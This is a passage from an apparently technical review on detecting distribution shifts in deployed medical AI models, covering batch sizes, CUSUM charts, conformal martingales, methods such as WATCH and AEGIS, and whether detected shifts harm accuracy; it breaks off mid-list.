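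Suppose the company has 19 academic centres, and community hospitals' scores average one standard deviation higher. The rank test will then raise an alarm at 23% of ordinary community hospitals instead of 5%. Whether these alarms are false depends on what the company wants to know. They show that community hospitals differ from the validation sites, but they don't distinguish a community hospital with a faulty camera from the ordinary ones.

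The opposite error is harder to notice. A careful company might recruit hospitals with as many different cameras and populations as possible. If these hospitals' scores vary twice as widely as those of typical customers, the false-alarm rate drops below 1%, but the detection rate for a problem hospital three customer standard deviations above the average also falls, from 85% to about 32%.

The effective number of validation hospitals may also be smaller than the actual number, because hospitals with the same scanner model can form a single cluster, as Filiot and colleagues found. If 12 hospitals belong to three chains of four, and scores from hospitals in the same chain have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 12 hospitals are equivalent to about five independent ones. A new hospital from a fourth chain is not exchangeable with them.

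Large hospitals often treat sicker patients. The assumptions of Lee and colleagues allow for this, but Mallick and colleagues require the number of patients to be unrelated to what the patients are like. Lee and Ren (2025) make a similar assumption in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*. They extend hierarchical methods to several new groups at once, such as health records from different hospitals. Their method selects individuals who probably have a certain outcome while limiting the expected share of wrong selections. A company that connects a large teaching hospital and several small clinics in the same month should first check whether the number of patients at each site is related to what those patients are like.

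Some violations have a practical remedy. If the validation images are three years old, every new hospital will look unusual because cameras and software have changed since. The company can avoid this by scoring last month's patients from the known hospitals alongside the new batch. It can deal with the academic bias by drawing its validation sites at random from the list of intended customers, or by ranking community hospitals only among other community hospitals. The second option requires 19 community hospitals for a 5% test.

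As more customers join, the number of alarms helps show whether the validation hospitals are representative. Suppose a company with 19 known hospitals connects 20 new ones and ranks each separately against the 19. It should expect one alarm. The 20 tests are dependent because they share the same known hospitals, just as conformal p-values for patients are dependent. If all 39 hospitals are exchangeable, three or more alarms occur only if the three highest scores all belong to new hospitals. The probability of this is (20 × 19 × 18)/(39 × 38 × 37), or about 12%, compared with 7.5% if the tests were independent. Three alarms are therefore weak evidence that the validation hospitals are unrepresentative. Eight would be strong evidence, since the probability of eight or more is only 0.2%.

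## Setting the batch size, the testing schedule and the false-alarm limit

A monitor keeps testing for as long as the hospital uses the model. Whoever sets it up has to choose how many patients go into a batch, how often to test, and how many false alarms to tolerate. A large batch can reveal subtle shifts that a small one misses, but it takes longer to fill, and the model keeps diagnosing patients in the meantime.

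### What it costs to wait for a full batch

A clinic that sends 20 patients a day needs 25 days to fill a batch of 500. Suppose the model gets 46.6% of referral decisions wrong on the clinic's new scanner, as it did on the Heidelberg device at Moorfields. About 233 of the 500 patients would receive a wrong decision before the first test, compared with about 28 at the model's usual error rate of 5.5%. With batches of 100, the first test would come after five days and about 47 errors.

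Smaller batches have a lower detection rate, though, and the clinic tests them more often, which causes more false alarms unless each test is stricter. The next table compares batch sizes, with the test for each size made strict enough to give one false alarm per 500 days on average. It assumes unrelated patients, a very large reference set, and a shift that starts with the first patient of a new batch and moves the average of one measurement by 0.3 standard deviations.

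| Patients per batch | Days to fill | False-alarm rate per batch | Detection rate per batch | Average number of patients before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.2% | 4% | 500 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.4% | 16% | 245 |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 66% | 151 |
| 200 | 10 | 2% | 97% | 206 |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 100% | 500 |

Batches of 100 work best here. Daily batches of 20 do no better than batches of 500, because the daily test has to be so strict that it detects the shift only 4% of the time. But if the shift were a full standard deviation, the daily test would detect it 92% of the time, and the alarm would come after about 22 patients. The best batch size therefore depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. A real shift can also start partway through a batch, and the patients from before the shift then weaken the evidence.

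### Telling two hospitals apart in AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) used real patient data to measure the effect of batch size in *AEGIS*, a system for deciding when to update a medical AI model and when to warn that the current one is at risk. In one of its two test cases, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the intensive-care records of two hospitals, A and B.

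The monitor runs a KS test on each of 34 features, with a Bonferroni correction. Its drift score is the share of features that differ significantly from the reference. A score of 0.30 or more counts as minor drift, and a score above 0.90 triggers an alarm about the model in use. Afdideh and colleagues set these thresholds using Hospital A alone. They then compared a random reference set from Hospital A with 100 random batches of other Hospital A patients and 100 random batches from Hospital B, at each of six batch sizes. The AUC in the table is the probability that a batch from Hospital B has a higher drift score than one from Hospital A.

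| Patients per batch | AUC | Average score, Hospital B | Detection rate at 0.30 | False-alarm rate at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.266 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.396 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.538 | 100% | 0% |

With batches of 100 patients, the score separated the two hospitals almost perfectly, but the preset threshold of 0.30 detected none of the batches from Hospital B. A batch reaches that threshold only if at least 11 of the 34 features differ significantly, and with 100 patients only about five did. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the score rose with batch size because larger batches make more of that difference detectable. A threshold that suits one batch size is therefore wrong for another.

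The method therefore needs about 500 patients more because of its threshold than because of the data. A simpler rule would raise an alarm if even one feature differed significantly, since the Bonferroni correction already limits how often that happens by chance. Nearly all the Hospital A batches had a score of 0, so the AUC of 0.82 at 25 patients implies that this rule would have caught about two-thirds of the Hospital B batches of that size. It would have caught nearly all the Hospital B batches of 50. Afdideh and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for small batches or accumulating evidence over several batches.

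The absence of false alarms in the 100 batches is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if the batches were independent, a true rate of up to 3% could produce none, and Afdideh and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee a zero rate. More importantly, they drew the batches at random from one pool of Hospital A patients, which makes those patients exchangeable with the reference set. A real batch consists of consecutive patients, who share a season, a team of doctors and a laboratory machine. Real batches therefore vary more than random ones, and the experiment did not measure how much more.

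The data also come from only two hospitals, so they test detection of only one difference. If another hospital resembled Hospital A more closely, detecting the difference might require far larger batches, just as the batch size needed on retinal images depended heavily on the kind of shift. The features summarise each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so a live monitor using them would have to wait until patients leave.

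### A hundred hospitals, every night

Suppose a company monitors 100 hospitals and tests each one every night at the 5% level. If nothing changes, it gets five false alarms a night on average, or about 1,800 a year. At the 0.01% level, the same 36,500 tests a year produce about four false alarms.

A permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Raising an alarm at 0.001 would produce about 37 false alarms a year. Using 9,999 shuffles takes ten times as much computation and lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0001, which the test reaches only if no shuffle gives a statistic as extreme as the real one. The KS test calculates its p-value from a formula, so the number of shuffles does not limit it.

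To keep a detection rate of 80%, a simple test on averages also needs nearly three times as many patients at the stricter 0.0001 level as at the 5% level. The calculation assumes that each hospital's patients match its reference set, which after installation should consist of the hospital's own accepted patients.

Health services have faced this problem before in monitoring hospital quality. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) reports that Imperial College London has issued monthly alerts about mortality in English hospitals since 2007. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) studies charts with a preset false-alarm probability for each hospital and each performance indicator. It points out that a hospital's volume and its usual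 failure rate both affect the results, so one threshold for all hospitals would be unfair.

### Control charts add up the evidence

Testing each night separately ignores patterns across nights. If the average is slightly too high, no single night may stand out, but ten such nights in a row would be unusual. Control charts, which factories developed for quality control, track the measurement over time.

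Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, adapted two such charts to medical images. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, first compute how far each image's features lie from the reference images, then average this distance over each day. The three-sigma chart raises an alarm if the day's value lies more than three standard deviations from its usual mean μ₀. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps two running totals:

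- Sᵢ⁺ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁⁺ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)
- Sᵢ⁻ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁⁻ − xᵢ + μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the value on day i, and σ is the usual standard deviation of the daily values. The allowance k, often set to σ/2, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. S⁺ grows when values are persistently high, and S⁻ grows when they are persistently low. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit h, commonly 4σ.

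If a shift raises the daily value by σ, S⁺ grows by σ/2 a day on average and passes 4σ after about eight days. In a clinic with 20 unrelated patients a day, this shift equals only 0.22 standard deviations of the single-patient values. The table compares the methods for this shift, assuming independent, normally distributed daily values.

| Method | False alarms a year at 100 hospitals | Average days to detect the shift |
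|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart | 99 | 44 |
| CUSUM with h = 4σ | 217 | 8 |
| CUSUM with h = 8σ | 4 | 16 |
| Separate nightly tests at the 0.0001 level | 4 | 520 |

Doubling the CUSUM threshold h doubles the detection delay but cuts false alarms about fiftyfold. When both methods are set to give four false alarms a year, the CUSUM detects this shift in 16 days, while nightly tests take well over a year. Nightly tests are still useful for large shifts, which they can detect immediately.

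Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. In one experiment, up to 1% of the images were CT slices from the wrong viewing angle during the first month, rising to 3–5% in the second. The CUSUM raised an alarm after two to four days, depending on k, with no false alarms in the first month. The three-sigma chart raised only one alarm, on day 37, because averaging each day's images hid the few deviant ones. In a similar experiment with foreign images among chest X-rays, the CUSUM raised an alarm after one or two days, while the three-sigma chart came close to its limit without crossing it.

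A single month without a false alarm is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since even the CUSUM with h = 4σ would get through 30 days without one more than 80% of the time. In the test that introduced chest X-rays of children among those of adults, the CUSUM did raise several false alarms before the shift. Zamzmi and colleagues attribute them partly to the range of ages, because the X-rays of older teenagers look much like those of adults. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports that the monitor detected the shift within a day.

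These charts raise false alarms more often than planned when patients or days are correlated. Suppose that patients examined on the same day have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they share an operator. The daily average of 20 patients then has a design effect of 1.95. If the clinic has computed σ from shuffled validation images, its three-sigma chart will raise a false alarm about every 32 days instead of every 370, and its CUSUM with h = 4σ about every 27 days instead of every 168. Estimating σ from real daily averages, collected at that clinic while the model is known to work, corrects this. It does not help if one day's value also predicts the next, as during an influenza outbreak, because small deviations then continue for days and the CUSUM adds them up as if they were a shift.

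### Tests that remain valid at every look

A control chart will raise a false alarm eventually, even if nothing changes. Conformal martingales instead limit the probability of ever raising one, however often the staff look at the result. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before the next patient arrives, choose a bet ε of −1, 0 or 1, using only the earlier results.
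3. Compute the patient's conformal p-value p, the rank of the patient's score among familiar patients.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5).
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches a limit c. Otherwise return to step 2.

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The multiplier then averages 1 whatever the bet, so the expected wealth after the next bet equals the current wealth. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the company sets c = 100 at each of 100 hospitals, the expected number of false alarms across all of them is at most one over the life of the system.

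After a shift, a well-chosen bet increases the wealth. Suppose new patients look more unusual than earlier ones, so that their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. A bet of −1 multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p for each patient. The wealth then grows by about 19% per patient and reaches 100 after about 27 patients. A real monitor needs longer because it first has to learn which way to bet.

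The guarantee requires each p-value to be unpredictable from the earlier ones. The standard method is to rank each patient among all previous patients, including those who arrived after installation, which makes the p-values independent if all the patients are exchangeable. But after a shift, unfamiliar patients join the comparison group and make later unfamiliar patients look normal. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports simulations of a shift that came early in deployment and reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of conformal martingales detected it.

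Keeping the reference set fixed avoids this contamination but makes the p-values dependent, as with Fisher's method. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a frozen reference set in this way and states that its false-alarm limit is therefore not proven, only checked on simulated streams. An exact solution comes from Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. A reference set of n patients divides the scale of scores into n + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the probability that new patient t falls into interval j is

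- (1 + number of earlier new patients in interval j) / (n + t)

The scores of four reference patients create five intervals, and the first new patient falls into each with probability 1/5. If that patient scores above all four, the next one will too with probability 2/6, because the reference set has probably missed some high scores by chance. The monitor bets against these corrected probabilities, so it does not treat chance gaps in the reference set as a shift.

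The correction makes a shift harder to detect. Kuang and Xia show that a reference set of fixed size limits the detection rate of any method that works for every distribution, no matter how many new patients arrive. In their method, with 1,000 reference patients and a shift present from the start, the thousandth new patient contributes on average about half as much evidence as the first. The method's false-alarm guarantee, like that of the corrected threshold for Fisher's method, holds only on average over possible reference sets.

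A long quiet period also delays detection, because a bettor who keeps betting while nothing changes tends to lose money and has to win it back after the shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured this delay with simulated scores and 1,000 reference scores. An earlier method with a fixed reference set needed a median of 24 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation that came at the start, and 216 when the shift came after 4,000 ordinary observations. For a clinic with 20 patients a day, a shift after 200 quiet days would take 11 days to detect instead of about one.

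Their solution divides the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom starts betting at a different patient. The one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing on earlier patients. In a test where 8,000 undamaged photographs were followed by artificially damaged ones, this method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. The delay still grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the period before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM chart avoids it by allowing false alarms to keep occurring.

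### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm for any detectable change, even a harmless one. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by running two martingales side by side. One checks only the inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, while the other checks how well the model's predictions match the outcomes, which requires confirmed diagnoses.

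When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier instead of raising an alarm immediately. The classifier estimates how much more common each type of patient has become, and WATCH weights the calibration patients to match. If a hospital now treats twice as many young adults, each young adult in the calibration set counts for more. WATCH then uses these weights to compute the second martingale's p-values, and raises an alarm if that martingale's wealth still grows to the limit. If both martingales detected a change, the alarm suggests that the new patients are too unlike the calibration set for weighting to help. If only the second did, it suggests that the link between inputs and outcomes has changed.

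Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 observations. The change did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale adapted to the change and raised none. When they instead changed the link between inputs and outcomes, the alarm came after an average of 116 observations on the survey and 173 to 190 on two non-medical datasets. A sequential test of the error rate, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803 observations. At 20 patients a day, seeing 116 to 190 patients would take six to ten days, plus the wait for their diagnoses.

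WATCH can also detect changes faster with a weaker guarantee, which allows false alarms to recur but keeps the average time before one to at least c observations. With c = 20,000 and 20 patients a day, that is at least 1,000 days. The average detection delays fell to between 102 and 156 observations.

Weighting relaxes the assumption that old and new patients follow the same distribution, but other assumptions remain. The main version of WATCH assumes that patients are independent draws from one distribution before the change and another after it, and that the weights are estimated correctly. The more general theory allows a patient's distribution to depend on which patients came earlier, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added the restriction on order in a later revision, after finding that their original theorem was false without it.

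Clinics can easily violate such conditions. If a screening programme visits a school on Monday and a nursing home on Tuesday, patients on the same day resemble each other, so their order carries information. A martingale that bets on each patient can then grow large without any change in the programme as a whole. One remedy is to bet once per day, ranking the day's average among those of earlier days, so that only the days have to be exchangeable. But with the bets described above, the wealth can grow by at most 50% each day, so an alarm at c = 100 takes at least 12 days, however large the shift.

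### Rolling windows and seasons

A clinic can test its latest 500 patients every night instead of waiting for each new batch of 500. Each of these rolling windows shares 480 patients with the one before. For the shift of 0.3 standard deviations from the first example and a nightly false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the test has an even chance of detecting the shift once about 230 of the 500 patients date from after it. That takes 12 days, compared with 25 to fill a new batch. Because the windows overlap so much, alarms tend to come in runs, and the staff should treat each run as one event.

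The reference set can roll forward too, which keeps it up to date but hides slow changes. Suppose the average drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a week. A monitor that compares each week with the one four weeks earlier will only measure a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, even though the average moves by more than one standard deviation over a year. A fixed reference set reveals the whole change, so it is worth keeping one even when a rolling set is also used.

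Seasonal changes can cause false alarms. If the reference set covers a whole year, a January batch will contain a larger share of patients with winter infections, and a sensitive test will raise an alarm every winter. Comparing January with the previous January removes most of this difference, but the clinic needs at least a year of data, and a scanner replaced in the meantime will still show up as a difference. A company that serves many hospitals can instead compare each hospital's change since last month with the changes at the others. A bad influenza season affects most hospitals, so a change at only one is more likely to have a local cause, such as a faulty scanner. This comparison will miss a change that reaches every hospital at once, such as a software update from the scanner's manufacturer.

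### When one scanner is hidden among several

All these methods become less sensitive when a batch mixes sources, as in the unsorted teleradiology queue. A simple test then needs about 1/s² times as many patients, where s is the share from the changed scanner. In a rough check using AEGIS results, a batch of 1,626 patients, half from each hospital, had a drift score of 0.412, while batches of 500 patients from Hospital B alone averaged 0.396. Mixing in familiar patients therefore roughly tripled the number needed for a similar score, compared with the fourfold increase expected from the formula.

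The remedy is again to sort the patients, this time by scanner. Suppose a hospital examines 100 patients a day on five equally busy scanners, and a fault in one scanner shifts a measurement by half a standard deviation. A single test on all the patients together needs about 785 patients, or eight days, to detect the shift 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Separate tests for the five scanners, with a Bonferroni correction, need 47 patients each, which takes two to three days at 20 patients a day.

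More scanners make the correction stricter, but the effect is modest. With the 37 scanners at Moorfields, each test would need about 66 patients. Rarely used scanners are a greater difficulty, because one used for three patients a day would take 22 days to reach 66. The hospital could combine patients from all scanners of the same model. Batches would then fill sooner and still reveal most differences between manufacturers, but a fault in a single machine would again be diluted by data from the others.

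Grouping patients by scanner also slows detection when every scanner changes together. After a hospital-wide software update that causes the same shift, a pooled test would need only 32 patients, about a third of a day's total. A hospital can run both tests and divide the false-alarm limit between them. It may not need a test to detect a replaced scanner, because the first image's file header will normally show a new serial number.

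## Judging whether an unfamiliar batch is one the model gets wrong

A batch test can show that new patients differ from the reference set, but not that the model misdiagnoses more of them. A hospital will often gain nothing by switching the model off at every alarm, but if it ignores alarms it may keep using a failing model. Staff need to check separately whether the data changed, whether the model's outputs changed, and whether its accuracy fell.

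A shift is detectable if a test on the images or their features can find it, output-changing if it alters the distribution of the model's predictions, and harmful if it worsens a named performance measure. A model with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, so its outputs can change only if the images do, but images can change without affecting the outputs. Accuracy also depends on the true diagnoses, so it can fall while the images and outputs stay the same. For example, vaccination can make a disease less likely in patients whose chest X-rays look the same as before.

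### Changes that leave every output intact

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a shift that is detectable but cannot affect the outputs. They took two public chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on a collection called CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, and ran both on images from the NIH collection. Each classifier turns an X-ray into a representation h of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer computes the raw outputs z from it:

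- z = Wh + b

Here W is a matrix of learned weights and b a list of constants. Suppose h had only two numbers and the output was their sum. Adding 5 to one number and subtracting 5 from the other would change the representation but not the output. With 1,024 numbers and only 18 outputs, there are many such directions. The researchers started from the direction v in which the reference images vary most, and removed the part of it that affects the outputs:

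- v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is used when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. They then scaled v_null to three sizes and added each to every patient's representation, which gave six altered datasets across the two models. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

An MMD test on the representation raised an alarm in all six cases, but an MMD test on the outputs for five lung and heart findings raised none. The representations were altered no more than they were by ordinary image changes in the same study. The alarms were correct, since the representations had changed, but acting on them would not have prevented any wrong diagnoses.

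The representation test could also miss changes because it used 64 summary numbers instead of all 1,024. When Badea and colleagues made changes that didn't affect those 64, the test detected none of them.

They also tried the opposite, adding the same amount to all five raw outputs of every patient. This changes the probabilities but cannot change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. In a follow-up with two newer networks, the output test detected the four largest of six such changes, while the representation test detected none. An output test is therefore not just a less sensitive version of a representation test.

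### The best predictor depends on the kind of harm

In the main experiment, Badea and colleagues altered the X-rays in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and a blocked centre, each at three strengths. For each of the 30 conditions and both models, they compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms 3–7% of the time.

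Most of the change that the representation test detected could not have affected the model's predictions for the five findings. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by its squared length, lay in directions that the last layer does not use for those predictions.

The researchers then tested whether a monitor could predict the amount of harm without diagnoses. They fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image change on one model and used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind on the other model. The table shows the average prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average harm in the fitting data, so a value below 1 means the signal helped.

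| Signal | Brier score | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
| Change in average raw outputs | 0.705 | 0.931 | 1.094 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |
| MMD on the representation | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The change in average probabilities was the best predictor of the Brier score but made predictions of the AUC and F1 score worse. MMD on the representation showed the opposite pattern. This makes sense, because the Brier score depends on the size of the probabilities, whereas the AUC depends only on how they rank the patients. MMD on the probabilities was not the best predictor of any of the three measures but helped predict all of them, so it may suit a hospital that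 cares about several.

The original plan included a full statistical test only for the Brier score comparison. In that test, the first three signals in the table beat the simple guess, but MMD on the representation did not.

Better models might give a different ranking. The two classifiers had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714 on the NIH images, and the researchers kept both even though they had set a minimum of 0.75. The two newer networks passed the quality check and gave the same result for changes that leave the outputs intact, but with them MMD on the representation did help to predict the Brier score.

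The other limit is that the image changes were synthetic. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) measured how well such changes predict how chest X-ray models perform under real shifts. The best classical alteration, a change in sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real changes in performance. The correlation was 0.93 for counterfactual images, in which a generative model shows how the same X-ray would look with, for example, a different scanner. The 97% and 52% therefore show that the two tests respond to different things, but they are not estimates of alarm rates in a hospital.

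### Stable accuracy during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. In March 2020, COVID-19 brought in X-rays with a previously uncommon pattern, and many patients with other illnesses stopped coming.

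A classifier estimated the probability of each of 14 findings. The monitor combined these outputs with general image features and used an MMD test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. It raised alarms when COVID-19 arrived and when the first wave ended, both with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

Anyone using the AUC to detect a change in the patients would have missed the pandemic. The same result means that the alarm was not evidence that the AUC had fallen. Kore and colleagues see the alarm mainly as a reason to re-evaluate the model.

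The stable AUC also doesn't prove that the model was safe. It measures how well the model detected the 14 findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, which did not include COVID-19. A program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write those reports. Averaging can also hide harm. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 scores of some individual findings changed more.

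An alarm can also mean that the accuracy figures are out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks the model each month on 90 men and 10 women, which matched its patient mix at the time. Suppose the error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, so the check gives 9.2%. If 90% of the hospital's patients are later women, the real error rate is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

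The researchers also simulated changes in the patient mix, using sets of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but needed a 30% increase for inpatients or patients over 65 and a 40% increase for men. With sets of 500 images, it never came close to detecting the increase in men. How easily a test detects a group doesn't necessarily reflect how poorly the model performs on that group.

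### Shifts in seven Toronto hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for shifts that reduce a model's performance. Their model uses 91 features, such as laboratory results and admission details, to predict whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. The data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their monitor applied an MMD test to the model's outputs, the combination that had worked best on artificial shifts.

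The test detected differences in age, in admissions from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals, and in how many patients had blood tests for BNP (used for heart failure) and D-dimer (used for blood clots). It did not detect a difference between men and women, or an upgrade of the troponin test for heart damage at two of the hospitals. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data raised no alarm, but using a 14-day rolling window revealed a shift in April 2020.

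A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. A symmetric distance between the two sets of patients cannot reflect this difference, because it is the same in both directions. A test that uses the model's outputs can give different results in each direction, because the model is trained on only one of the two sets.

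The model performed much worse for some groups of patients after the shifts. With the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. With the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The shift from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.05 for older patients.

Whether performance appears to improve or worsen also depends on the measure. For younger patients, the same move raised the AUC by 0.07 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.26. The second measure depends on how many patients die, so part of the fall may reflect a lower death rate rather than worse predictions. Subasri and colleagues could establish the harm only because they had the outcomes, since the test on the outputs raised the alarms but did not measure any loss of accuracy.

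### Two explanations for the same outputs

A simple calculation shows why larger batches cannot solve this problem. Suppose a screening model has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 90% of patients with the disease, and a specificity of 0.90, so it leaves 90% of healthy patients unflagged. If π is the prevalence, the share of patients it flags is

- sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 flags 18% of patients when the prevalence is 10%: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%. At a new clinic, it flags only 11.6%. The disease may be rarer there, with a prevalence of 2%: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 11.6%. Or the prevalence may still be 10% but the sensitivity may have fallen to 0.26: 0.26 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 11.6%.

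| Among 1,000 patients | Validation | Disease is rarer | Sensitivity has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 116 | 116 |
| Flagged and sick | 90 | 18 | 26 |
| Sick but not flagged | 10 | 2 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% | 83.6% |

If the disease is rarer, the clinic misses 2 sick patients and doesn't need to act urgently, but it misses 74 if the sensitivity has fallen.

The full range of probabilities may not help either. Let f₁ be the distribution of the model's scores for sick patients and f₀ the distribution for healthy ones. The scores in a batch then follow πf₁ + (1 − π)f₀. Suppose a new scanner fails to show the disease in eight out of ten sick patients, so their scores follow f₀. The batch then has the distribution

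- 0.10 × (0.2f₁ + 0.8f₀) + 0.90f₀ = 0.02f₁ + 0.98f₀

This is exactly the distribution at a prevalence of 2%. The sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.26, as in the table. No test that uses only the outputs can distinguish the two situations, even with a million patients. A test on the images might detect the new scanner, but it would not show whether the scanner hides the disease.

Following up only the flagged patients would also be misleading. In the validation data, half of the flagged patients are sick. At the new clinic, 16% of them are sick if the disease is rarer and 22% if the sensitivity has fallen, so the dangerous situation would look better. The missed patients are among the 884 whom the model did not flag. Confirming the diagnoses of 50 of those, chosen at random, would usually find no sick patients if the disease is rarer and about four if the sensitivity has fallen.

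### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confirmed diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy without them. The simplest method averages the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any diagnosis for a patient. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its expected accuracy. If the model's confidence is 0.95 for half the patients in a batch and 0.65 for the other half, its estimated accuracy is 80%.

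Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence works if the new batch only contains more difficult patients and the model recognises them as difficult, but it fails if the same confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that assumptions about calibration are difficult to validate. In the screening example, a clinic with 90% correct decisions and one with 83.6% have the same distribution of scores, so any confidence-based method gives the same estimate for both.

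Confidence can still be informative in practice. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested PathGen-CLIP, which classifies tissue by comparing an image with short written descriptions. Their reference data came from the three Camelyon17 hospitals that share a scanner. From each of the other two hospitals in Camelyon17, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumour.

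Both new hospitals were far from the reference, with an MMD about 25 times as large as for batches from the reference hospitals. Yet the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at hospital 4 and rose slightly at hospital 5. The Mahalanobis distance, another measure, was about twice as large at hospital 5, where the model did well, as at hospital 4, where it failed.

To tell the two apart, Guan and Zhou used a confidence index, where pᵢ is the model's probability of tumour in patch i:

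- index = 2 × average |pᵢ − 0.5|

The index is 0 if every probability is 0.5 and 1 if every prediction is certain. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at hospital 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at hospital 5, and it moved in the same direction as the AUC in every batch. A version based on entropy gave the same result. They recommend using an input test to detect a change and the index to judge whether the change is doing harm.

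The 40 batches came from only two hospitals, so they are weaker evidence than 40 independent batches would be. Random guessing would get the direction right for both hospitals one time in four. Every batch also contained the same share of tumours, but in a clinic a change in that share could move the index on its own.

A model can also be confident and wrong. When Nielen and colleagues adapted a tumour classifier to one new hospital by making it more confident, it classified every patch as normal. So although a fall in confidence is a good reason to investigate a batch, a rise is only weak evidence that the model is safe to use on it.

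### Training a second model to predict errors

A second model can learn from past mistakes which patients the diagnostic model tends to get wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Train an error estimator on patients with known diagnoses to predict how large the diagnostic model's error will be.
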